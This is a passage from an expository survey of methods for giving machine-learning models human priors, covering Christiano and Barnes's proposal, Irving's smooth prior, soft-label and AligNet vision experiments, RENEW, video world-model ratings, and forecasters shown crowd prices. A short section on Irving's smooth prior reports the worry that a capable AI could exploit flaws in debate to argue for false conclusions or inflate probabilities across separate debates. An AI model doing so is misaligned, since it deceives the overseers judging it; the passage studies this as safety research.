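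The wolf description wins by 6.9, or odds of 1,000 to one, entirely because of the human prior. People who use the description can then recognise a husky on grass. A network trained directly on the photographs might have learned to rely on the white pixels and failed to recognise the husky.

This result depends on the two explanations fitting the labels equally well. If the description led people to confuse some huskies with malamutes, a similar breed, the white-pixel rule might fit slightly better. If the rule gave each label a probability of 0.96 and the description gave it 0.95, the rule would overtake the description after 660 photographs, despite starting 1,000 times less plausible. The human prior therefore determines the choice only between explanations that fit almost equally well. A text that combined the description with a note that all the labelled huskies were on snow might do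 better than either. It would gain the rule's extra fit, and readers would know not to rely on snow elsewhere.

Barnes acknowledges that the example is artificial, because an employer could give the workers a guide to dog breeds. The method is meant for subjects where no guide exists and the patterns are too complicated for people to infer from a few examples.

### Can people judge the text, and can a search find it?

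Critics doubt that people can supply a good prior, because people judge the probability of even simple statements badly, which is a large part of why they need science. Defenders of the method reply that science mostly works by collecting data, and that scientists still need a prior to choose among the endless theories that fit the data. They also argue that relying on human judgment should never make things worse, because people could adopt a network's prior if they came to think it was better than their own. This argument assumes people can tell when their own prior is worse, so it offers no protection against errors nobody notices.

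Long texts make the problem harder. If Z contains 1,000 independent claims that are each 99% likely, the chance that all are true is about one in 23,000. If each is 98% likely, the chance is about one in 600 million. Few people can reliably tell 98% from 99%, but the difference changes the score by 10, which is more than the gap between the two husky texts.

The search can avoid some of this because it only needs to compare texts. Christiano suggests asking people how many times more plausible one text is than another. When the two texts share most of their claims, errors about the shared part cancel. But if one text is much longer than the other, people who are overconfident about every claim will penalise the extra length too little. Z can also express uncertainty, for example by giving a range of 2 to 3 for the number of people each infected person infects. Prior(Z) then becomes a penalty,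 based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, for how far the beliefs in Z depart from what people believed beforehand.

Searching over texts is hard too. Ordinary training uses gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the error, but sentences have no such gradient. Christiano and Barnes suggest having people propose texts and edits, and training a model to imitate their proposals and so guide the search. The imitation of people's answers would need to be accurate only for texts close to the current one. Christiano was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve these problems, but he noted that the search must be nearly as easy as ordinary training for the method to compete.

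Language models have since made it much easier to generate and edit candidate texts. In *prompt optimisation*, a program searches for written instructions that help a language model do well on a task. This resembles the search for Z, but the reader is a language model and the score usually doesn't include how plausible people find the instructions. In June 2026, a comment on a paper about prompt optimisation linked to Barnes's post.

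Text may also be a poor way to store what a network has learned. A full description of what a vision model has learned would be extremely long, and Barnes doubts that written instructions would help anyone understand protein folding. She suggests making Z a neural network with notes on what its parts do. A person could run the network and interpret the results using notes such as "this part detects dogs' ears."

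The notes could be wrong. If a part that detects snow were labeled "husky detector", the package would fit the training photographs just as well. People would have to notice that this part responds without any input from the parts that detect ears, tails or fur, and then judge the package implausible. Using an annotated network as Z therefore still requires human judgment, and judging the inside of a network is much harder than making a judgment about dogs.

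Christiano later concluded that Z would probably have to be about as large as the network's weights, since the weights already condense the data. He wondered whether the method had only restated the original problem. If Z is that large, the method depends on progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Barnes finds this similar to Microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, study what it has learned and give people that knowledge without using the network directly.

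### AI helpers and rare failures

Even with a good Z, someone who has read a few pages will forecast worse than someone who practised on the past questions for years. Christiano therefore wants Z to grow into something like a library, which people would use with AI help. One form of help is *debate*, in which two AI models argue for different answers, citing short passages, and a person judges. Another is *amplification*, in which a person breaks a question into parts and gives the parts to models that learn to imitate her, including how she uses their help.

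Critics object that the original problem returns if the helpers learn on the old cases and then work on the new ones, because the helpers' own priors determine how they generalise. To avoid this, Christiano proposes training the helpers on both sets together, or training separate helpers for each set, so that helpers trained only on the old cases never work on the new ones.

The critics then ask why the helpers need Z when they could consult the old data directly. Defenders answer that some questions depend on patterns across all of that data, so a debate without Z might have to go through all of it for each such question. With Z, that work would be needed only once. This is a good reason to have Z if Z is much smaller than the data, but a weaker one otherwise.

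Random sampling also leaves rare failures undetected. Suppose a model learns from N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. If it gives a disastrous answer with probability 1/(10N) each time, it has about a 90% chance of getting through training without one, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano accepts this and claims only that the method makes the model's answers good on average and gives people a standard for judging its behaviour. Developers would still need other techniques, such as adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make the model fail and train it on those. He also expects that slightly altered pictures could still fool an image classifier built this way.

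### Irving's smooth prior

The method needs a single probability for Z as a whole. *Learning the smooth prior* (2022) explains why that is hard to get even if people can judge each statement. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote most of it in January 2021. It also includes his exchange with Rohin Shah and comments by Evan Hubinger, both alignment researchers.

Irving imagines Z as a network that generates statements. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Other versions replace "large" with "big" or describe huskies as closely related to wolves. A separate statement is that tomatoes are usually red. If each statement is 90% likely to be true, there is about a 90% chance that all the husky statements are true, because they are nearly always true or false together. Including the tomato statement lowers this to about 81%. Treating 100 versions of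 the husky statement as independent would give about a one in 38,000 chance that they are all true.

Sorting statements into independent groups would solve the problem if the groups had clear boundaries. But a network can move from huskies to tomatoes through a series of closely related statements, so there is no obvious place to divide them.

People usually manage by considering a few statements at a time. Irving hopes that the probability of Z could similarly be calculated from the probabilities of small groups of statements. This can't work in general. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed and there are three claims: the first coin landed heads, the second landed heads, and the two coins match. Each claim is 50% likely, each pair is 25% likely, and all three together are also 25% likely. If the last claim instead says that the coins differ, every claim and every pair is as likely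 as before, but all three can't be true at once.

Shah suggested settling the probability of Z by debate. The debaters would repeatedly split Z in half and pick the half they disagree about, until a single sentence is left for a person to judge. Irving replied that if the person judges only one or two statements, the procedure assumes that small groups of statements are enough. Shah answered that the judge would need the probability of the last sentence given all the others. The judge couldn't assess that directly, so Shah thought the debate would have to continue.

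Shah also worried that a sufficiently capable AI system would find the cases where that assumption fails and use them to argue for false conclusions. Irving compared the problem to numerical software whose rounding errors have a proven limit that even cleverly chosen inputs can't exceed. A safety margin might work similarly. But nobody can set the margin without knowing how badly the assumption can fail, and Irving was not sure the method works at all.

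He did think it could add something to debate. An AI system could exaggerate the probability of whatever is under discussion, and no single debate would expose this. If the system gave each of ten rival explanations a 30% chance in ten separate debates, each answer might sound reasonable, but the total would be 300%. A method that estimates the probability of Z as a whole has to check such totals.

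Irving takes another example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. If Cowen is right, an AI system that recommended both policies in separate conversations would contradict itself. Hubinger proposes letting debaters cite what their opponent would have said on another question. He also compares Z to the market in AI safety via market making, a proposal in which a trader can show the market's probabilities on other questions. Researchers now use consistency tests of this kind to check AI forecasters.

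### One judge or a crowd

Christiano's proposal doesn't specify whose prior the system should learn or what to do when people disagree. Using a crowd would reduce the effect of individual carelessness, as averaging did in Stinson and colleagues' experiment with general-knowledge claims. Specialists could judge the parts of Z they know about. But if doctors judge the medical claims and economists the economic ones, nobody may notice how the two sets of claims depend on each other, which makes Irving's problem worse.

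The way people answer also affects the result. Barnes considers it unreasonable to ask labellers for probabilities, and would instead have them choose the more plausible of two texts. Training on many labellers' choices would pool their judgments, but it could lose how much more plausible one text is than the other. With the usual comparison loss, a difference of 3.9 between two scores means that 98% of people would choose the higher-scoring text. If everyone can see that one text is slightly more plausible, nearly everyone will choose it, and the model will learn a large difference. The method adds plausibility to fit, so an inflated difference can outweigh real evidence. Christiano's ratios would avoid this if people can estimate them.

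If people do give probabilities, averaging log Prior(Z) across judges produces a logarithmic pool. This suits the method because, as long as the judges agree on how well each text fits the data, the analyst will choose the same text whether they pool the judgments before or after adding the fit. But it gives sceptics a lot of influence. If one judge gives a text a 10% chance and another gives it 0.001%, the linear pool is 5% and the logarithmic pool is 0.1%.

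Adding judges doesn't remove a bias they all share, and this method relies on people's judgment where the data can't correct it. Suppose the judges were Londoners in 1850, most of whom believed cholera came from foul air. If the worst-smelling districts also had the dirtiest water, bad air and bad water would explain the deaths equally well, and the judges' prior would favour bad air. The final model would then predict cholera in a smelly district with clean water. In the 1850s the physician John Snow separated the two explanations by comparing households that were in the same districts but got their water from different companies.

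## Laboratory experiments: vision models and models of physical change

Researchers have run real tests similar to Barnes's hypothetical example of a husky on grass. They train an image classifier on human judgments and then test it on pictures unlike the ones it learned from. Experiments on models that predict physical change are newer, and the most direct one used a program in place of people.

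### Training on the spread of labels

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, paid 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs, into ten categories such as deer, horse and truck. About 51 people labelled each picture. The researchers used the share of people who chose each category as the picture's soft label and called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H.

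They trained eight kinds of neural network on these soft labels and, for comparison, on the usual single labels. The soft labels raised accuracy on other CIFAR-10 pictures from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a deliberately mismatched set, in which zebras counted as horses and gazelles as deer, they raised it from 49.4% to 51.4%.

The soft labels made more difference to the probabilities. *Cross-entropy* is the average negative logarithm of the probability a network gives to the right label, so confident mistakes raise it the most. Soft labels lowered it from 0.7 to 0.5 on the ordinary pictures and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the mismatched ones. Networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

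Any method that makes a network less certain might have had the same effect. Peterson and colleagues therefore took networks already trained on 50,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and trained them further in several ways, including mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels and needs no people. For a network called VGG, cross-entropy measured against people's answers was 0.54 after more training on single labels, 0.47 after mixup and 0.34 after training on human soft labels. On a newer set of similar pictures with single labels, the figures were 0.62, 0.56 and 0.49. Against CIFAR-10's own single labels, all three versions scored about 0.2, so the human labels improved this network's single-label scores only on the newer pictures.

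Collecting 51 answers per picture is expensive. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked fewer people about each picture but collected more information from each person. Their 248 participants gave the most likely label with a probability, a second label if they wanted, and any labels they considered definitely wrong. The researchers collected about six such answers for each of 1,000 pictures, most of which they chose because people had previously disagreed about them.

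The table shows the results when the researchers changed only the labels of 900 of these pictures and left another 6,100 training labels unchanged. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10H pictures held back from training. Uniform labels give every category the same probability, so they contain no information about the picture.

| Labels for the 900 pictures | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
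| Usual single labels | 2.03 | 0.277 |
| Uniform labels | 1.60 | 0.203 |
| One label each from about 51 people | 1.33 | 0.201 |
| Probabilities from about six people | 1.37 | 0.203 |

Six people who gave probabilities were about as useful as 51 who gave single labels. But human judgments may not explain the improved calibration in the last column, because uniform labels reduced the calibration error just as much. The human labels improved the cross-entropy more than uniform labels did, because they contained information about which wrong answers were nearly right, such as "truck" for a car.

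The test also counted a prediction as correct if it matched the label most people gave. If most people mistook a blurred frog for a bird, a network that predicted "bird" with high confidence would score better on calibration.

Asking for probabilities also took longer. Each answer took a median of 32 seconds, against about 1.8 seconds for a single label, so six people giving probabilities spent 192 seconds on a picture, while 51 people giving single labels spent 92. Collins and colleagues estimate that six people would take 77 seconds to name the two likeliest labels without any probabilities. When they simulated this by splitting the probability evenly between the two labels, cross-entropy was 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full answers, and calibration was no worse. Those differences are within the margin of error. The full procedure is easier to justify when annotators are scarce, because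 with only one annotator per picture, networks trained on the richer labels were clearly more robust to small, malicious changes to the pixels.

### AligNet: from odd-one-out choices to new weights

Labels for single pictures give little information about how categories relate. A classifier can recognise lizards correctly and still represent them as similar to plants, because the colours and backgrounds match. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this with a method called AligNet, described in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which was published in *Nature* in November 2025.

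The human judgments came from THINGS, a dataset in which 12,340 people looked at three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. Nearly everyone shown a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake picks the cake. THINGS has 4.7 million answers but covers only 1,854 pictures. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that a powerful vision model trained directly on so few pictures overfits immediately and loses many of its earlier skills. AligNet avoids this by training a "teacher" model first.

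THINGS records only the answers people chose, so the researchers had to estimate how uncertain people were. They used a Bayesian model that gives each picture a position in a space of concepts and a variance for each dimension. They sampled 50 sets of positions and averaged the predictions. This gave a probability for each of the three possible answers, even when only one person had judged a trio of pictures.

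The teacher was SigLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, which turns each picture into a list of numbers, x. The researchers kept the network's weights fixed and fitted only a linear map, x′ = Wx + b, so that the similarities between the new lists would reproduce the human probabilities. They converted similarities to probabilities by exponentiating the similarity of each pair and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all three pairs. Suppose the similarity is 2 for a fox and a cat, and 0.5 for either animal with a starfish. The exponentials are 7.4, 1.6 and 1.6, so the probability that the starfish is the odd one out is 69%.

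A penalty discouraged the map from changing SigLIP's similarities more than necessary. The map raised the teacher's agreement with people's choices from 44.2% to 61.7%. People disagree with each other too often for any model to score much above 66.7%.

The researchers then used the teacher to produce judgments that no person had made. They clustered about 1.3 million pictures from ImageNet, a much larger collection, by the teacher's similarities. They drew ten million trios from these clusters, each with two pictures from one cluster and a third from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for the three answers.

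Finally, they trained other vision models, the "students", to match those probabilities. The quantity to minimise was:

loss = average KL(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities) + λ‖θ − θ*‖²

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. θ is the student's weights, and θ* is its weights before this training. The second term penalises changes to the weights.

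In Bayesian terms, that penalty has the form of a normal prior centred on the original weights, and λ sets the prior's strength. The human judgments, extended by the teacher, are the data. The prior at this stage is therefore the network's earlier training, although AligNet is often described as putting human priors into a network. The aligned network becomes a human-influenced prior only when someone uses it to learn a new task.

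### What changed in the students

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. Some trios of pictures showed broadly different things, some came from a single category and required fine distinctions, and others had two pictures from one category and one from another.

Agreement with people rose most on the broad comparisons. The original networks chose the same picture as most people in 36% to 57% of trios, where guessing would give 33%. After AligNet, all of them agreed with the majority in 66% to 69% of trios. A single person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time, so the aligned networks predicted the typical answer better than a typical participant did. Agreement on fine distinctions rose less. Most networks started between 46% and 58% and ended between 59% and 63%, still below the human figure of 66%.

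The networks were trained to agree with people, so tests on ordinary vision tasks are more informative than measures of that agreement. In one test, a simple classifier learned each category from a single labelled picture, using the network's representation. The researchers compared four networks before and after alignment on ten datasets, and accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases. Under O'Hagan's rule of thumb, a benefit is expected with so little data. The aligned networks also did better when the training and test pictures showed different subtypes of the same category. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

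A before-and-after comparison can't show that all of these gains came from human judgment. The students also learned from SigLIP, itself a strong model, and the ten million trios contain no more human information than the original answers in THINGS. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared AligNet with an unaligned baseline on cases where the two disagreed, and every participant agreed with AligNet more often. That is good evidence that the students learned from the human judgments, though it concerns agreement with people and not accuracy on other tasks.

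The judgments in THINGS also influence how the teacher handles trios that no participant saw. If participants tended to group pictures by whether something is alive, the teacher would tend to group a million new pictures the same way, including pictures of rare objects that the original collection doesn't contain. This is probably harmless for classifying household photographs, but ordinary ideas of similarity could be a bad guide for sorting mushrooms by toxicity, since a deadly species may look very like an edible one.

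### Human hesitation and true probabilities

People take longer over choices they find difficult, so Muttenthaler and colleagues used response times as a stand-in for people's uncertainty. They compared these times with how evenly each network spread its probability over the three answers. For the broad comparisons, the rank correlation between the two measures was between −0.01 and 0.18 for the original networks and about 0.5 for the aligned networks.

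A rank correlation with response times depends only on the order of the questions from easy to hard, so a higher one does not mean that a network is better calibrated. Suppose one network is 60% confident on easy questions, 55% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones, while another is 95%, 90% and 85% confident. If both are right 60%, 55% and 50% of the time, the first is perfectly calibrated and the second is badly overconfident, but they would have the same rank correlation with response times.

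Calibration also requires a correct answer to compare with, and whether a fox or a starfish is more like a cat has no answer apart from what people think. On factual questions, people can be quick and wrong. Someone may immediately group a dolphin with a shark rather than a cow, although the dolphin is a mammal. A network that copied both this response and its speed would be confident in an error that most of the crowd shares.

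Human hesitation can still be useful. For example, a photo-sorting program could send a person the kinds of pictures that people usually find difficult. But a developer who wants the network to be right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence has to check its predictions against known answers, just as Stinson and colleagues used known answers to correct their crowd's ratings.

### Comparing imagined steps for realism

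A vision model represents what is there. Given the present state of the world and an action, a transition model assigns a probability to each possible next state. In *offline reinforcement learning*, an AI agent can't try things in the real world, so it learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and practises inside a transition model trained on them. If the model wrongly allows the agent to walk through a wall, the agent may learn to rely on that error. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

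When recordings cover some situations poorly, the usual remedy is to keep the agent away from those situations. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose repairing the model instead, using people's sense of how objects behave. Someone who couldn't steer a robot can usually see that a cup shouldn't pass through a table. Participants compare two sequences generated by the model and pick the more realistic one. They have to be asked about realism, because someone asked which route through a maze is better might choose a shortcut through the wall.

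The training works much like the comparison loss described earlier for human preferences, but it changes the transition model itself where the usual method trains a separate model of what people want. For a sequence σ, let ℓ(σ) be the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the transition model gives to each step. Then:

P(σ₁ is chosen over σ₂) = 1/(1 + exp(ℓ(σ₂) − ℓ(σ₁)))

loss = −log P(the chosen sequence wins)

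In the experiments, each sequence was a single step. If the model gives the two steps probabilities p₁ and p₂, the first formula becomes p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Suppose an agent walks into a wall, and the model gives a 20% chance that the agent stays where it is and a 60% chance that it passes through. The predicted probability that a person will choose "stays" is 0.2/0.8, or 25%, and the loss if they do is 1.39. If training reverses the two probabilities, the loss drops to 0.29.

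The loss would be the same for a model that gave these steps 3% and 1% and put the other 96% on something absurd. Comparisons are an inefficient way to learn because each one gives only the relative probability of two outcomes, whereas a recorded transition gives the correct next state directly.

Training models from scratch on small puzzles took many comparisons. A model of a 10×10 maze trained on a million comparisons did about as well as one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions, and the same was true for Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. On a sliding-tile puzzle, the model trained on comparisons did much better, with an average error of 0.01 against 0.66. At five seconds per comparison, a person would need nearly 1,400 hours to make a million of them.

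### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

RENEW reduces the number of comparisons it needs by concentrating on states where the transition model predicts poorly. To find them, it trains three versions of the model and looks for states where their predictions differ. It starts most of its imagined steps in those states, collects comparisons, retrains the models and repeats the search.

The researchers tested this on maze models, each trained on 500 recorded transitions. The table shows the percentage of transitions the models predicted correctly before and after training on another 1,600 comparisons.

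| Maze | Before | Randomly chosen comparisons | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10×10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15×15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20×20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In the 10×10 maze, accuracy rose by 9.6 points with RENEW and by 5.6 points with random comparisons, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on careful selection. RENEW's advantage over random comparisons shrinks in the larger mazes, and in the 20×20 maze the margins of error overlap.

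In Sokoban, random comparisons made an already trained model worse, while RENEW improved it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that comparing steps the model already predicts well can overwrite correct knowledge. But in two tasks with continuous motion, a car climbing a hill and a swinging two-part arm, random comparisons produced lower errors than RENEW's selected ones when both methods had plenty of training steps. The three models' disagreement was a less reliable sign of error in those tasks.

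### No people took part in RENEW

A program with access to the true next state produced all the labels in the RENEW experiments, for both the 1,600 comparisons and the million, by choosing whichever candidate was closer to that state. Its labels were free of errors caused by fatigue or misunderstanding, and it could detect differences too small for anyone to see. Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that with labels like these their method is a diluted form of ordinary supervised learning, and they list tests with real people among the most important next steps.

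The results show that accurate comparisons can repair a transition model. Whether people's comparisons are accurate enough will depend on the kind of error they are judging. Bhamidipaty and colleagues target only gross violations, such as objects vanishing or passing through each other, and cite *WorldModelBench*, a 2025 study with 67,000 human annotations, as evidence that people judge these reliably. Relying on people's comparisons for subtler physics would be riskier. For example, many people expect a ball that rolls out of a curved tube to keep curving, and pooling their comparisons would teach the model the same mistake.

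Human comparisons could also distort the model's probabilities even if every answer were right. Someone who knows that a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time will choose heads every time they are asked which result is more realistic, so the loss keeps falling as the model moves towards 100% heads. The model would learn the 60% figure only if the person chose heads in 60% of the comparisons. Comparisons of how plausible two texts are have the same problem.

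Related work has used human judgments less directly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used licensed drivers' preferences to make simulated traffic more realistic, and a 2019 study that used pilots' preferences to tune a model of encounters between aircraft. Both studies trained a reward model on the preferences, then used it to shape the simulation. The judges were also specialists, while the argument for RENEW is that ordinary people's intuitions would be enough.

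### Ratings of generated video

Some world models can take a photograph of a robot arm and an instruction to pick up a cup, and generate a video of what would happen. Developers use these videos to train robots and to choose between possible actions, so a video in which the cup rises before the gripper touches it can teach a robot something false.

*WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had four annotators with robotics experience watch about 2,000 generated videos. They answered seven yes-or-no questions about each video, such as whether objects passed through each other, whether contact explained each movement and whether the robot followed the instruction. GPT-6 Astra then wrote an explanation for each violation, with hints from the annotators where it couldn't find one, and the annotators threw out the items the model got wrong. This left more than 12,000 ratings.

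The researchers used the ratings to train an automatic judge. An early version tended to miss subtle violations, so they gave violations more weight in the loss. On 1,400 held-out ratings, the final judge agreed with people more closely than GPT-6 Astra did.

Chu and colleagues used it to score 13 world models, with one point available for each of seven questions. Kling 3.0 scored highest with 6.60, followed by MiniMax H3 with 6.56 and Seedance 2.0 with 6.55. All 13 did worst on contact and on how objects move when supported or dropped. Even the top three lost points on each of these questions in 14% to 17% of films.

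The order of the top three means little, because the gaps are tiny and the judge makes mistakes. The judge was trained on videos from MiniMax H3, Seedance 2.0 and a version of Cosmos 3, and the held-back ratings came from the same families of models, so it is less certain how closely it agrees with people about the other models, including the winner. The low scores for contact are more convincing because they appear in every model.

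These ratings measured the world models without changing them, as did those in *WorldReasonBench* (2026). Fifteen people trained for an hour, then judged whether videos showed the change that a picture and a prompt implied. Their judgments are used to check automatic judges.

A developer could go further and train a world model to get high scores from a judge like the one in WorldPhy. The human ratings would then shape the model's predictions, but so would the judge's errors. If the judge missed a cup that floats for two frames, training wouldn't discourage that fault. It might also favour videos where the fault occurs in places the judge doesn't detect. To check for this, the developer would need new human ratings of the trained model's videos.

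### Descriptions and advice in words

A person can state a whole rule in a sentence but can convey little about why something is wrong through a rating or comparison. In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases in Machines*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) trained agents to uncover hidden patterns on a grid and, at the same time, to predict representations of people's descriptions of those patterns. These agents behaved more like people than agents trained with program-generated descriptions did. The researchers attribute this to the abstract concepts in human language. Nobody writes down a probability in this method, but the descriptions make some patterns easier for the agent to learn than others.

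Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built advice into an explicit Bayesian model. Their agent played ten simple video games made of coloured squares without knowing the rules. One player, a person or another agent, wrote advice after finishing a game, and the next player read it before starting. The agent combined the advice L with its own experience E to judge each possible set of rules T:

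P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

The prior P(T) favours simple rules. For example, it gives any two kinds of object only a 25% chance of affecting each other. The agent gets P(E | T) by simulating the game under the proposed rules and counting how often the simulation produces the events it saw. For P(L | T), it uses a language model to estimate the probability that someone who believed those rules would write that exact message. "Avoid yellow at all costs" is more likely if yellow squares kill the player.

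Human judgment therefore enters as evidence, through the likelihood, and the agent's own prior is unchanged. The advice also helps the agent search for rules. A game with five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of rules, too many for the agent to consider, so it keeps 20 candidates and revises them. The language model generates suggested revisions that fit the message. When the researchers removed these suggestions, learning slowed but was still faster than without any advice.

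The experiment included 120 human players, divided into groups that got no advice, advice from people or advice from the agent. Human advice reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. In four of the games, players who had read warnings about dangers died 37% to 67% less often. A plain language model that got the same messages hardly improved, which suggests that the agent's explicit model of the rules accounted for much of its improvement. Advice helped human players least in games that depended on fast reactions.

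About 11% of the human messages contained mistakes. In one game, a message warned that harmless green squares were dangerous. The person and the agent who received it never touched green squares in the first three rounds, while other players touched them about five times.

This case complicates the argument that data eventually override a wrong prior. A single harmless collision with a green square would have been strong evidence against the warning, but the players followed the warning and so never had one. In the restaurant example, closures are recorded whatever the analyst believes, whereas an agent that acts on its beliefs also determines which data it sees. A mistaken judgment can therefore last much longer than its weight in Bayes' rule suggests. The agent of Colas and colleagues values exploration, which limits the problem, but it cannot estimate how reliable an adviser is.

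Each message came from one player, so the experiment didn't test advice from a crowd. Colas and colleagues suggest that combining several advisers, or choosing better ones, would prevent some failures. The agent would then have to account for advisers relying on the same evidence, since several might repeat the same false warning about green.

### When a learned prior outweighs the video

World models can also retain assumptions that no person gave them. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies priors that come from how often each kind of behaviour appeared in a model's training data. If most balls in the training videos bounced strongly, the model may predict a strong bounce even when the video it is given shows a ball that barely bounces.

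Their benchmark, TailWorld, tests this with collisions between two simple objects. The model first watches a video that shows how bouncy the objects are or how their masses compare. It then sees half a second of a new scene with the same objects, before they touch, and has to predict the next five seconds. The researchers calculate two plausible futures for each scene, one using the rule in the video and the other using the rule common in training. The two futures are identical until the objects collide, after which the model's prediction can be closer to one or the other.

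Rare rules always made up 5% of the training examples, while the common rule appeared one, four or sixteen times as often as the rare ones. Making the common rule more frequent could therefore strengthen the model's prior without giving it less experience of the rare rules.

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the problem with MaNGO, an existing method for adapting to new physical conditions. When a rare rule governed a collision, MaNGO predicted paths closer to those the common rule would produce. Cosmos, a large video model that the researchers used without further training, also got the collision wrong. The scenes were simple and artificial, so the evidence is narrower than the paper's title suggests. But the errors are hard to blame on missing information, because the video had shown how the objects behave.

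Their own method, RIFT, separates the evidence from the prior. It compares the video with a library of rules from training and chooses the rule *e* with the lowest value of:

E(e) − τ log n(e)

E(e) measures how badly the rule explains the video, including how much the method had to adjust the rule to make it fit. n(e) is the number of training examples with that rule, and τ sets how much weight this number gets. If we read E as a negative log-likelihood, the formula is Bayes' rule with a prior proportional to n(e) raised to the power τ. This prior works like the power prior that Ibrahim and Chen used to discount a source.

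Suppose the common rule appeared sixteen times as often as the rare one. With τ = 1, the method chooses the rare rule only if the video favours it by more than 16 to 1. With τ = 0.5, the threshold falls to 4 to 1, and with τ = 0, any advantage is enough. A developer can change τ after training, which isn't possible when the prior is spread through millions of weights.

In the two-dimensional scenes, RIFT's predicted positions were off by an average of 9 centimetres, compared with 18 for MaNGO, the next best method. In the three-dimensional scenes, RIFT's error was 10 centimetres, and the next best method's was again 18. RIFT also had the lowest error on videos of real pendulums. It did worse than some of the other methods when it had no video to learn the rule from.

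Setting τ to zero discards useful information if strong bounces really are sixteen times as common as weak ones where the model will be used, especially when the video is short or unclear. If strong bounces were merely easier to film, though, the training frequencies are a base rate from the wrong population, as in Saka's court cases. People who know the place where a robot will work could estimate how common each kind of object is there. Their estimate would replace n(e) in the formula, and the robot could still override it after watching one ball land.

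## Benchmark experiments: AI forecasters that are shown the crowd's forecast

The setting τ in RIFT lets a developer decide how much weight a prior gets. An *AI forecaster*, a system that gives probabilities for future events, often has no such setting. If a developer adds "the market says 36%" to its prompt, the weight of that figure depends on how the language model responds. Researchers can measure the effect by running the same model with and without the figure. They can also check whether the model's forecasts were more accurate than the market's.

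### In the prompt, in a blend, or as a pull

The easiest method is to put the crowd's forecast in the prompt, along with the question and any news reports.

In a blend, the model answers without seeing the price, and the developer then takes a weighted average of the answer and the price. Developers often choose the weight by testing it on past questions.

A third method pulls the model's answer towards the crowd's, and pulls harder when the model is unsure. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, derives a formula for this as part of a system called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, or BLF. The system answers each question K times, with separate searches each time. If ȳ is the average log-odds of those answers and μ the log-odds of the crowd's forecast, then:

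log-odds of the final answer = αȳ + (1 − α)μ, where α = Kτ²/(Kτ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the model's answers, and τ² (unrelated to the τ in RIFT) measures how far the best answer tends to be from the crowd's. The crowd's forecast counts as much as σ²/τ² runs of the model. Suppose five runs average 60% and the crowd says 30%. If the crowd counts as one run, the final answer is 55%. If the five runs disagree so much that the crowd counts as five, the final answer is 44%.

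This rule works poorly when runs of the same model share a mistake. If all five misread an article in the same way, σ² will be small and the formula will give the crowd very little weight.

### ForecastBench's ten-day-old price

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that releases new questions every two weeks and scores the forecasts as events unfold. No model can have learned the answers in training, because they don't exist yet when the models make their forecasts. Half of the standard questions come from datasets (for example, "Will the number of protests in Niger rise by at least 10%?"). The other half are *market questions*, taken from Polymarket, the play-money exchange Manifold, and two forecasting sites, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

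Each market question comes with a *freeze value*, the crowd's forecast on the day the organisers put the question set together. They do this ten days before forecasts are due, to leave time for surveying people, so the freeze value in the prompt is ten days old by the due date.

In the first round, in July 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.133 on 76 market questions without the freeze value and 0.107 with it. When it was also given news articles, its score was slightly worse, at 0.112. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) points out that the market price alone scored 0.096 on these questions, so the model would have scored better by copying the price it was given.

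ForecastBench now reports results on the *Brier Index*, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Because forecasters answer different sets of questions, the organisers first adjust for difficulty. On market questions, they subtract the squared error of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's squared error, then add back the market's average error across all the questions.

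In a forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recomputed the scores from the benchmark's public data and code as of 11 August 2026. The organisers run their own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the crowd's price (the "freeze value") and once without it. Over 30 pairs of runs, the median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Seeing the price improved the score in 29 of the 30 pairs, but copying it would have scored 70.9.

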